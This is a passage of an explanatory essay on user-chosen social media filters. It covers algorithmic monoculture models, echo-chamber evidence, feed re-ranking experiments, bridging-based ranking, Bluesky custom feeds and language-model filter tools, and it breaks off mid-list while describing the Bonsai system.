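*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

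Suppose Ann would be worth 20 to either firm, Bob 12 and Cal 6. The algorithm always puts Ann first, but it cannot tell Bob from Cal and orders them at random. Each firm's own recruiters are less reliable. Half the time they produce the order Ann, Cal, Bob, and half the time Bob, Ann, Cal, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A firm hiring alone would get 20 with the algorithm and an average of 16 with its recruiters. With two firms, the average value of a firm's hire depends on what both of them use:

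| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 15.25 | 12.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17.25 | 14.5 |

A firm gains 2 by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 14.5 each, although they would have got 15.25 each by keeping their recruiters. The firm that hires second gets Cal half the time when both use the algorithm, but Cal is hired only a quarter of the time when both use recruiters, because one recruiter's list often starts with Ann and the other's with Bob.

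Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under several standard assumptions about errors in rankings. However accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would be better off if neither used it. Unlike the harm in the crop disease comparison, this harm doesn't require a breakdown. It is closer to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

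The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%. In another, three firms choosing from four candidates get an average of 0.551 each instead of 0.552. A shared algorithm gives better results than separate recruiters if it is accurate enough. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking does no harm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, work out how large the loss can get. The best total value the firms could achieve together is never more than twice the total they achieve when each chooses its ranking method for itself. This holds for any number of firms and methods, provided that each method is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cal, the two totals are 30.5 and 29, a ratio of about 1.05.

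The proof starts with the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If another firm has already hired one of them, that person's value still counts towards the total. If one is still available, a firm could switch to the method it would use under the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as it would there. Since no firm wants to switch, each firm must already be getting at least that much. One of these two groups of people accounts for at least half of the best total, which gives the factor of two.

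This guarantee weakens if the methods are biased. If the right order is sometimes only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to 5. If bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow with the number of firms. A limit of 2 prevents firms from losing more than half the possible value, but losing half would still be serious.

With many firms, independent judgments can help much more. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that many firms with independent evaluations collectively hire almost only the best applicants. Successful applicants may still prefer a shared evaluation, because it gives everyone who is hired their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the advantage for firms depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common, almost every applicant will find some firm that greatly overrates them, and with enough firms, hiring becomes no better than a lottery.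 Feeds might have a similar problem, with almost every post overrated by some filter.

### Does one algorithm shut out the same people everywhere?

A more familiar worry about monoculture is that someone the algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. Researchers call this outcome homogenisation. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues documented it in 2022, finding that separately deployed models gave the same people the same decisions.

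Hedden and Raghavan think this worry is mostly mistaken in hiring, because a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of 6 cases with a shared ranking and in 12 of 36 with separate rankings, which is a third either way. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, since investigators have only one ranking to examine.

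But this reply depends on each person taking only one job. Hedden and Raghavan contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Posts are more like awards, since a post that every filter likes can reach everyone. If every filter demotes an author, hardly anyone will see that author's work. Readers will spend their limited time on other authors instead, but that attention could all go to a few of them. The worry about exclusion is therefore probably stronger for feeds than for hiring. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also cites a 2024 study by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, in which simulated recommenders made people's consumption more alike over time.

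### Who finds the better option?

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. Suppose a new local news site gets few clicks on its first day by bad luck. A filter that always shows whatever looks best will stop showing the site, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake.

They test this with a model in which people choose one after another between two options. Each option succeeds with some fixed probability that nobody knows, and everyone starts with the same few trial results. Each person then picks the option with the better record so far. In a monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In a polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. After 1,000 choices, the researchers check whether all the results combined point to the option that is more likely to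 succeed.

In the simulations, separate groups identified the better option more often than a single group did, and increasing the number of groups improved the results. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that a polyculture is more likely to succeed if the process runs long enough, provided the two probabilities differ and neither is 0 or 1.

A group can settle permanently on the worse option after an unlucky start. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of doing so, given the starting results. The chance that five separate groups all do so is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If at least one group settles on each option, evidence about both keeps accumulating, and someone who can see all of it will eventually know which is better.

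Someone has to share findings between groups, because a group that has settled on the worse option keeps using it until its members learn what the others found. In a system of many filters, users would need reviewers or researchers to compare results. Without them, society might produce the evidence it needs but be unable to use it.

### Why not combine the many into one?

In these models, a polyculture of many algorithms does better than a monoculture of one when all the algorithms are about equally good. But Hedden and Raghavan show that one algorithm can do at least as well as the polyculture if it is what they call an ensemble, which combines all the information the separate algorithms have.

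In one simulation, firms choose from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. The firms do best when they all use the average of every firm's estimates (the ensemble). They do slightly worse when each firm uses its own estimate (the polyculture), and worse still when they all share one ordinary algorithm. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out.

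The ensemble also does well when firms learn over time. In another simulation, firms hire from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds and see how everyone performs. The polyculture makes better hires than the ordinary monoculture and, by the end, is better at identifying the best candidates. The ensemble makes much better hires than either and ends up about as good as the polyculture at identifying the best candidates.

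An ensemble could also make gaming the system less worthwhile. With many separate algorithms, a job applicant might study one firm's test and ignore the rest. If every firm uses the average of all the tests, doing well on one helps less, and becoming a better worker may be the easier way to raise the average.

The ensemble is hard to build. If one firm uses a personality test and another examines candidates' social media accounts, someone would have to collect both kinds of information for every candidate, and the improvement might not be worth the cost. Competing filter providers might also refuse to share the data that make their filters distinctive. A polyculture doesn't need them to agree to share data, which is a practical advantage even if the ideal ensemble would perform better.

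### How independent are the algorithms?

Shared mistakes weaken these advantages of polyculture. Hedden and Raghavan note that human recruiters are not fully independent either, because they share biases such as overrating attractive people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. If this is also true of filters, a polyculture could become less diverse as its filters improve.

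Whether retraining helps depends on the cause of the error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers several models trained on the same data. Some errors come from random choices made during training, so retraining may correct them. Others arise because the data lack the relevant examples, and then every model may fail even after repeated retraining.

Suppose one post in a thousand is of an unusual but valuable kind. A random sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. If five providers learn from the same sample and it contains none, all five lack examples of that kind. This suggests that independent filters need some independent data, as well as different owners and different code.

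The exploration argument has other limits. Google, Netflix and most other large platforms already show some lower-ranked items to find out whether people like them. Readers also explore without meaning to when they have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations. In some models, a little of this variety is enough for a single algorithm to learn well.

Competition can also discourage platforms from experimenting. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models platforms that compete for users while learning what to offer them. A platform that experiments gives some users worse results today and may lose them to a rival. The paper finds that intense competition pushes platforms to offer only what currently looks best, which leaves users worse off. Platforms experiment more when some users stay regardless. The reluctance to switch seen on MovieLens may therefore help by giving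 a new or struggling filter time to learn. But it also protects bad filters, so it is hard to say how much reluctance is ideal.

### What carries over from hiring to feeds?

None of these hiring models includes a feed, so applying them to one is an inference. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result probably applies least to feeds. The firms in their model lose because only one of them can hire Ann, and the other has to take the algorithm's unreliable second choice. Two readers can read the same post, so neither has to take a second choice.

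The exploration result may fit feeds better than hiring. Even if every firm uses the same algorithm, they cannot all hire the same person, so some have to try other candidates. A platform, however, can show everyone the same few popular posts and learn almost nothing about the rest. How large this problem is in practice depends on how much platforms already experiment, which the models do not measure.

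The limit of two on the loss gives little reassurance about feeds. The proof assumes that each firm receives the full benefit or harm of its own choice, but a reader who chooses a misleading filter also harms other voters. The proof does not show how large that harm could be.

In the hiring models, an ensemble helps because each candidate has a true value, and pooling several estimates of it gets closer to the truth. The same should work for a filter that judges whether a link is a scam. But when one reader wants the council report first and another wants the insult, neither is mistaken, and averaging their preferences produces a compromise that might not suit either of them.

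A single algorithm could rank posts differently for each reader, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the person a post insults. Ensembles are therefore most useful where people agree on what the filter should achieve and disagree only about the facts.

### What happens in simulated markets for recommenders?

*Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025), from a group at the University of Colorado, simulates something closer to a market for filters. The simulated users are based on 600 people from a set of real film ratings. The researchers exaggerated the tastes of the 10% who liked Westerns most and reduced everyone else's interest in the genre. One film provider offered only Westerns, and nine offered a mixture.

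At first, a single general recommender served everybody, and the Western fans got much worse recommendations than other users. The researchers then added a second recommender that offered only Westerns. Users picked a film each day and could change recommenders every 30 days if they were dissatisfied. The Western fans did much better, while other users did slightly worse, probably because some of them tried the Western recommender and disliked it. The mixed providers lost views because the Western fans no longer had to choose from films they did not want.

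McKinnie, Buhayh and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, used a larger set of ratings from 6,040 people, about 1.5% of whom preferred horror. Adding a horror recommender raised the score for how well recommendations matched those users' tastes from 0.246 to between 0.50 and 0.53. The score for everyone else barely changed. Clicks for studios that mainly made horror films rose from 68 to between 286 and 660, depending on what happened to users' data when they switched recommenders. For other studios, the change ranged from a 7% loss to a 12% gain.

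A 2026 study from the same group, *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, repeated the exercise for films, books and video games. For each, it tested three recommendation methods under four rules about users' data, giving 36 combinations in total. Users with the niche taste gained in 35 combinations. Other users gained in only 7, though most of their losses were small. Niche creators gained in 23, but niche book authors usually lost. These authors were already doing about as well as other authors before the change, so they had less to gain from a specialist recommender.

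The four rules differ in whether a user's history moves to the new recommender and whether the old one keeps a copy. One might expect people to do better if they can take their history with them. For niche users, the opposite was often true. The difference was largest for a method that relies on similarities between items:

| What happens to a user's history | Films | Books | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
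| Stays with the old recommender | +46.5% | +7.1% | +192.2% |
| Deleted | +46.5% | +6.0% | +192.2% |
| Moves to the new recommender | −4.2% | +6.4% | +28.2% |
| Both recommenders can use it | +7.1% | +6.7% | +22.2% |

The figures measure how much niche users gained or lost compared with having only the general recommender. The researchers attribute the results to the many curious visitors with mainstream tastes who also tried the niche recommender. When their histories were transferred with them, the niche recommender learned from data that had little to do with its regular users. The rule made little difference for books, where niche and mainstream readers had similar tastes.

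This suggests that a market for filters could start working before platforms agree to share users' histories, at least for specialist tastes. Portable data need not be bad for users, though, since a sensible provider could ignore irrelevant histories, and people may want to move or delete their data for privacy.

The simulations may overstate how well niche recommenders would work in practice. They score recommendations by how well they match a user's favourite genres, and the niche recommender offers only items in the niche genre, so its intended users are almost certain to benefit. The simulations also fix the niche in advance, whereas a real provider would have to find an audience and pay its costs. A platform might get much the same result by adding a horror section to its own service.

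The simulations also measure only what users and creators gain. A horror fan who watches more horror does little harm to anyone else, but McKinnie and colleagues warn that people could also choose recommenders that work as echo chambers or promote harmful content.

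## Do user-chosen filters divide people or harm others?

Letting people choose their own filters could fragment society and harm others. People might pick filters that agree with them and end up with few facts or subjects in common. A filter that suits the person who picked it might also feed harassment, incitement or false health claims that hurt somebody else. Supporters of middleware acknowledge both dangers. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) lists polarisation, echo chambers and fragmented norms among the risks of middleware, along with harassment and harmful content that persists.

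Division and harm can occur separately. If a million people each had a different hobby feed, they would have little in common but might not harm each other. A filter that promotes a fake cancer cure could attract members of every political party and still lead a parent to refuse treatment for a child.

### Starbird's criticisms and Fukuyama's reply

*Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society* (Reisman, 2021) describes a Stanford conference session at which Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington, challenged Fukuyama's plan. Fukuyama's group had by then scaled the plan back, partly to protect users' personal data and partly to make it less threatening to platforms. His colleague Ashish Goel demonstrated a browser app that showed tweets with labels from a service the user had selected. One service might mark a tweet as unverified, while a stricter one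 might label it misleading and hide the text. The group hoped to add ranking later.

Starbird objected that labels on individual posts miss the main problem, which is how algorithms recommend and amplify posts across whole networks. Studies suggested that labels were ineffective and could provoke reactions that increased polarisation. She also doubted that a variety of filters would break up echo chambers, and thought it might make them worse.

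Fukuyama agreed that worse echo chambers were a risk, but said the United States always runs this risk because it relies so heavily on the First Amendment. He wondered about revisiting the amendment but thought this was politically unrealistic.

He explained why the government could do little about partisan filters, but he didn't answer Starbird's question about what those filters would do. Her criticism of labels applies mainly to the scaled-back plan, since a provider that ranks the whole feed can change much more of what its user sees. Even that provider can't change what other people see and share. Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University argued at the same session that filters should examine how a post moves through a network, which requires data pooled from many users. Without that data, a filter might mistake an organised harassment campaign for a few unrelated rude replies.

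### How much do people seek out agreement?

People who choose a filter by reputation may well choose an organisation they already agree with. In an interview replayed on a podcast by Dan Fichter, the Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller imagines YouTube users subscribing to a ranking from Disney, the American Civil Liberties Union or their church. Someone could add a feminist group's block list on top.

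*Emotion as a cross-layer mechanism in filter bubbles* (He and Fan, 2025) concludes that algorithms amplify people's preference for agreeable information but don't create it. It cites a 2015 study of Facebook in which having similar friends narrowed what people saw more than the algorithm did. It also cites a 2024 study of search engines, which found that people often search for political subjects using words that already favor one side. Changing who controls the ranking would not remove either cause.

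Researchers disagree about how common echo chambers are. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media. Of these, 76 supported the idea that echo chambers exist, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Much of the disagreement came from the methods. Studies of who follows or reposts whom often found clusters of like-minded people, while surveys and studies that also counted newspapers and television tended not to find echo chambers. Both findings can be right, because someone who reposts only allies may still hear often from opponents. The totals are a rough guide, since most of the studies covered Twitter or Facebook, many were American, and journals may prefer positive results.

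Whether recommender systems polarise people is even less clear. Sadiq and Shukla (2026), in *Consensus or conflict*, reviewed 60 studies and found more direct evidence that these systems change what people see than that they change attitudes. A common theory is that people click on posts they agree with, the system shows them more, and their views harden. Only 14 of the studies directly showed even the first part of this process, in which a user's response changes what the system recommends next.

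Some evidence is more worrying. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, question whether media literacy, or a feeling that one's sources are varied, protects people from polarisation. They suggest that algorithms may make people's sources seem varied while exposing them to more partisan content. If so, people who want a broad filter may wrongly think they already have one. The problem may also be worse for health than for politics. According to *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, political echo chambers have limited effects on most users, but health information showed a marked divide, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

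These studies mostly concern filters that platforms chose. Reddit allows a partial comparison, because Hartmann and colleagues report that its customisable algorithms expose people to more varied views than Facebook's do. But some Reddit forums were still echo chambers, including one for the men's rights movement, and Reddit differs from Facebook in many other ways.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own feeds from a fixed pool of items. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random selections did. The difference was greatest among the top items, where the engagement-maximising feed put engagement ahead of trustworthiness. But in the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences removed opponents' tweets, so people who choose their own filters could get feeds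 that are more trustworthy but also more one-sided.

Letting users choose their own filters probably wouldn't divide a whole country into isolated groups, since most people also get information from friends, television and other sites. The risk is greater for people who rely on one source, and on subjects where a small misinformed group can do serious harm.

### What happens when outsiders re-rank a feed?

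Two field experiments have tested whether an outside filter can make people less hostile to their political opponents. Both used browser extensions that reordered posts without the platform's cooperation.

Piccardi and colleagues studied 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and published the results in *Science* in 2025. An AI model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and classed the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. On average, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

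The researchers only took measurements for the first three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added hostile posts to other people's. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics. Each change had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
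| Average posts moved or added per user per day | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Each change in warmth is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly.

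An outside filter can therefore reduce hostility, but a filter built for the opposite purpose can increase it. The second kind might be easier to run, since adding about 11 posts a day had roughly as large an effect as moving 85 down. That comparison is uncertain because the margins of error were wide, and either effect could have been close to zero. The study also ended too soon to show whether the effects last.

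Users might not notice a harmful filter either. About three quarters of all participants, including the controls, said the extension had not affected their experience of X. A provider could make its users more hostile without losing many of them.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Three alternatives had won a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two.

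| Filter | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
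| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five filters, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term increase, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party and well-being did not change significantly, and neither did news knowledge, even with the filter that added news.

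The team had preregistered ten main outcomes, so one false positive would not be surprising. But all five filters moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to that in the earlier X study. The data could not show whether any filter worked better than the others. The final survey took place in January 2025, so it measured the effects of three to four and a half months of altered feeds.

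Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a filter for everyone. Their extension did not work on phone apps, where most people use social media. Users who became less hostile might also share posts that were less hostile, and politicians and journalists might adapt what they write to the new ranking. These last two effects would be weaker if only a minority of users chose the filter.

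### Ranking posts by whether both sides approve

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people from opposed groups approve of. X uses a version of it in Community Notes to decide which user-written corrections to display. A simple form scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less.

Suppose 70% of a platform's users belong to one political group and 30% to another. The table shows what share of each group approves of four posts.

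| Post | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the smaller group | 80% | 5% | 57.5% | 5% |
| Photograph of a sunset | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Report on a council meeting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accurate report that the larger group's mayor took a bribe | 20% | 80% | 38% | 20% |

Ranking by overall approval puts the insult first, because the larger group can outvote the smaller one, while bridging puts it last. But bridging also places the sunset above the council report, and it ranks the bribery story well below both because the mayor's supporters dislike it. Bridging can therefore reduce hostility but also hide news that people need. It might work better combined with measures of accuracy and importance.

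Real systems are more complicated and use different definitions of bridging. Diverse Approval came closest to the version in the table, but it used an AI model's predictions instead of real votes. Its effect on polarisation was not significant. The two Uprank filters assessed the wording of posts without checking whether both sides liked them. So the evidence for ranking by approval across groups is weaker than the experiment's main result might suggest.

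### Would people choose it?

Participants in the experiment did not choose their filters, but they rated their experience. Across the five filters, their ratings fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The fall was not significant for the filter that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray suggests that the team may not have tested the filters enough with users, or that reading more news about the other side may be unpleasant.

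With the filters, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are small, so a provider could probably offer such a filter without driving its users away. The exception was Diverse Approval, which significantly reduced time on X.

Still, people may tolerate a filter without wanting to switch to it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 40% of the time and a baseline feed 38% of the time. If people are that divided about feeds made to their own specifications, a filter designed mainly for society's benefit could struggle to attract them.

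The people who choose a bridging filter may be the ones who need it least. Some members of the research team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose bridging feeds. It should give better evidence of how many people want them. If demand is low, these filters would have much more effect as defaults than as options.

### When the harm falls on someone else

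Even a perfect filter cannot fully protect its user from the effects of other people's filters. Someone who is being harassed can hide the abusive posts, but strangers can still read her address and turn up at her door. People can partly avoid fragmentation by choosing a broader filter, but they may have no way to avoid harm that results from other people's choices.

A filter can also affect far more people than use it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* explains that when ordinary users share false claims, the claims reach much larger audiences than their creators could reach alone. Suppose 10,000 people choose a filter that promotes a fake cure, and 5% of them repost the claim to 200 followers each. The claim goes out 100,000 times, which is ten times the number of people who chose the filter.

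The followers' own filters could stop much of this, which is an advantage of having many filters. But a few successful filters may be enough to do harm, as in the earlier calculation about a measles outbreak. As Fukuyama argued, middleware could still keep a dominant platform from spreading such claims far more widely, but that doesn't protect people whom a smaller group can hurt.

A company's engagement ranking can also harm others by spreading the same rumour. But a single company can correct its ranking for everybody, while each provider in a market of filters can correct only its own.

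### What should apply to every filter?

According to Reisman, supporters of middleware accept that it cannot solve everything and would combine it with other remedies, provided these don't amount to censorship. Better defaults are the mildest remedy. A platform could start people on a filter that ranks constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, and let them switch. This would reach the many people who never change their settings, but it would do little about people who want to harass others, because they can switch to another filter.

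Another remedy is to limit how far illegal content can spread. If someone reports a post as a criminal threat, the platform could stop recommending it to strangers while a moderator or court decides whether it is illegal. If the report proves false, this does less damage than deletion, but the platform should tell the author, because demotion is hard to notice. Piccardi and colleagues lowered hostile posts without removing any, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had been cautious about removal because of concerns about censorship. But a post that a filter moves far enough down may still reach almost nobody.

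The strongest remedy is a minimum set of rules that every filter must follow. The rules could ban criminal threats, fraud and direct incitement to violence, and leave each provider free to rank everything else. The platform that stores the posts could enforce them by removing banned posts before any filter receives them. A provider that supplies its own posts would have to apply the rules itself.

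Each candidate for writing those rules has drawbacks. Legislators are accountable to voters, but they could ban criticism of themselves. A platform can act quickly, but letting it write them would return some of the power that user choice was supposed to take from it. An association of filter providers would spread control more widely, though large providers might use it to exclude small ones.

Whoever sets the floor decides what any filter may show. If the floor wrongly bans a true story, no filter can show it, however many there are. This is a good reason to keep the floor narrow. In one reasonable arrangement, legislators would define the banned content, platforms would apply the definition, and independent courts would hear appeals. The rules and the number of removals should be public.

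A narrow floor would leave some serious harms in place. A ban on illegal content, for example, wouldn't cover the many false health claims that are legal in the United States. Extending the floor to such claims could prevent some illness, but an official or company would have to decide which medical claims are false, sometimes before the evidence is clear, and people couldn't escape a mistake by switching filters. Defaults and filters that people can leave would be a safer way to deal with most lawful falsehoods, even though some people would be hurt by claims that a stricter floor would have stopped.

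## How could a system of user-chosen filters be built?

People can leave a filter only if somebody has built another one that works with the same posts and the same friends. Whoever builds it needs at least eight things:

- access to posts, because a filter cannot show a post it never receives;
- access to behavioural data, such as clicks and viewing time, if the filter is to learn what each user likes;
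- enough computing power to sort the posts before the user gives up waiting;
- a way to combine filters, so that someone can use one provider's ranking with another's labels;
- discovery, meaning some way for users to find and compare providers;
- payment for the people and machines that do the work;
- privacy protection, both for the user and for other people whose posts pass through the filter;
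- a default for people who never choose, and for moments when the chosen filter fails.

A large platform already has most of these. An outside provider has to get them, and the three main ways to do so differ mostly in how much help the provider needs from the platform.

### Reordering what the platform has sent

A browser extension can filter posts without the platform's permission. It reads the posts as they arrive on the user's computer, reorders them and displays the result. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* calls this client-side access, because it changes only what the user sees. With server-side access, a tool exchanges information with the platform's computers.

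*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of this kind for X. When a user opens the feed, the extension scrolls ahead out of sight until it has collected about 70 posts. It sends them to a server, where an AI model rates them, and then reorders them in the feed. This takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to deliver enough posts.

But X chose those 70 posts from a much larger pool. If X ranked the council report 400th in that pool, the report never reached the user's computer, so no extension could move it up.

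An extension can, however, fetch posts from elsewhere. One filter in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added news articles from outside the feed, and Compass, an extension for YouTube's short videos, searches YouTube for suitable clips and inserts them. The extension still has no access to the posts that the platform considered and rejected, so it has to rely on the platform's search or on an outside source.

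Extensions also work mainly in desktop browsers, because phone apps rarely allow this kind of modification. Other tools depend on a platform's official data connection, which the platform can close. Block Together let Twitter users share lists of blocked accounts until Twitter stopped people from exporting the lists. Block Party, an anti-harassment service with paying customers, had to shut down its Twitter tool after losing access to Twitter's data.

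Some companies have succeeded by connecting to a rival's service against the rival's wishes. In the mid-2000s, Facebook let its users message people on MySpace, which was then much larger. But a filter provider that hopes to serve millions of people can hardly count on restoring its connection every time the platform changes its code. Connecting without the platform's consent is best for experiments and for people keen enough to install software.

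### Asking an outside server for the feed

A network can instead let outsiders supply feeds from the start. Bluesky does this through the AT Protocol, a public set of rules that anyone's software can follow to exchange posts. Someone other than the platform writes and runs the rule that selects posts for a custom feed. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) consider Bluesky's custom feeds the first large-scale example of middleware for recommending posts.

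Suppose a journalist runs a custom feed about local councils. Her server listens to the "firehose", a public stream of new Bluesky posts, and keeps the identifiers of those that match her rule. When a user opens her feed, this happens:

1. The user's app sends Bluesky's servers a request that names the feed.
2. Bluesky's servers look up the address of the journalist's server and pass on the request, with a signed token that identifies the user.
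3. The journalist's server applies her rule and replies with an ordered list of post identifiers. The list contains no text or pictures.
4. Bluesky's servers look up each identifier and add the text, pictures, author's name and number of likes. They leave out posts that their authors have deleted and posts by accounts the user has blocked.
5. Bluesky's servers attach any labels from the labelers the user subscribes to. A labeler is a service that marks posts or accounts, for example as spam or gore.
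6. The app hides, covers or shows each labelled post according to the user's settings, and displays the finished feed.

Suppose the journalist's server lists five posts, but the second post's author has deleted it and a labeler has marked the fourth as gore. A user who hides gore sees the first, third and fifth.

This arrangement limits the journalist's role. Her server doesn't store pictures or manage accounts, and she cannot edit anyone's post. Her ranking also works with labels from organisations she has never heard of, much as the designers of PICS intended in 1996. Users can search for feeds in the app and pin the ones they like.

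But Bluesky's servers handle every request made through its app, so the company could refuse to contact a feed or drop posts from it. Because the protocol is open, another organisation can run servers that do the same job. Running them is expensive, so Hogg and colleagues expect a few large indexing services to support many small feed providers.

The journalist also knows less about her readers than Bluesky does. She can see their posts, likes and follows, which are public, but not how long they look at a post. In interviews, feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that they lacked detailed data on what readers did and got little feedback. Many would also have lacked the technical skill to use such data. Bluesky's main app has no tool for making custom feeds, so most creators rely on outside services such as SkyFeed and Graze.

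A filter provider that cannot see viewing time will find it harder to learn people's tastes, but also harder to build a feed that keeps them scrolling against their better judgment.

### Getting a large platform to open up

The third route is for X, Facebook or YouTube to add an interface through which outside providers could rank posts. It would reach the most people, because nobody would have to switch networks or install anything.

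The obvious way to build such a system is to send every new post to every filter provider. Hogg and colleagues put the number of posts on X at perhaps 500 million a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. A provider would have to receive, store and index them, then choose among hundreds of millions in a fraction of a second whenever someone opened the app. Handling video would be much harder.

The platform could instead run the provider's program on its own servers in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the program could use the platform's indexes and behavioural records but could not send them anywhere. A small provider would then need no data centre and would never see anyone's data. But the platform would have to become something like a cloud-computing company, partly for the benefit of its own competitors. Hogg and colleagues think this unlikely without a share of the revenue or a legal requirement.

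Their example of a company opening up by choice is Apple. The iPhone had only about a dozen apps when it went on sale in 2007, and Steve Jobs did not at first intend to let outsiders write more. Apple later let them, and the new apps made people want the phone more. Outside filters might make a social network more attractive too, but the comparison is imperfect because outside apps helped Apple sell phones, whereas an outside ranking would replace the part of a social network that keeps people looking at advertisements.

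Apple decides which apps to accept in its App Store and what share of their sales to take. A platform with the same power over filters could reject the ones that reduced viewing time most. A law could force a platform to open its interface, but it would also need to specify who gets access and on what terms.

### Filters written in ordinary language

Access to posts is of little use to people who cannot tell a filter what they want. Older tools made users write keyword rules, while newer ones use language models that can follow a description in everyday words. Researchers have tested four of these newer tools.

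Alexandria offers a library of 78 values, such as "Wisdom" and "Adding humor", drawn from six published lists. Users assign a weight between -1 and 1 to each value they care about. The AI model rates from 0 to 2 how strongly a post expresses each of these values. Each rating is multiplied by the value's weight, and the results are added to give the post's score.

Suppose a user gives informativeness a weight of 0.8, humour 0.5 and offensiveness −1. The council report rates 2 for informativeness and 0 for the others, so it scores 1.6. The insult rates 1 for humour and 2 for offensiveness, so it scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The report now ranks first, if X sent it.

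Checked against human raters, the model was right about whether a value was present 81% of the time. In interviews, 10 of the 12 people who tried the extension preferred the full library to a shorter list. In a larger test, 257 people used the extension for about ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library. Those 44 set weights on about 38 values each, almost half the library, and nearly a third of them set a weight on even the least popular value. Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence for a large library, though it may also show that people adjust whatever sliders they are given. Few people could have thought carefully about 38 values in ten minutes, and the test was too short to show whether they would have kept their choices.

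El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, let Bluesky users describe a whole feed. Their system works in four stages:

1. Planning: a language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of what to include or limit, which the user can edit.
2. Sourcing: the system collects recent posts from those accounts, feeds and searches.
3. Curating: a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and the system removes the zeros.
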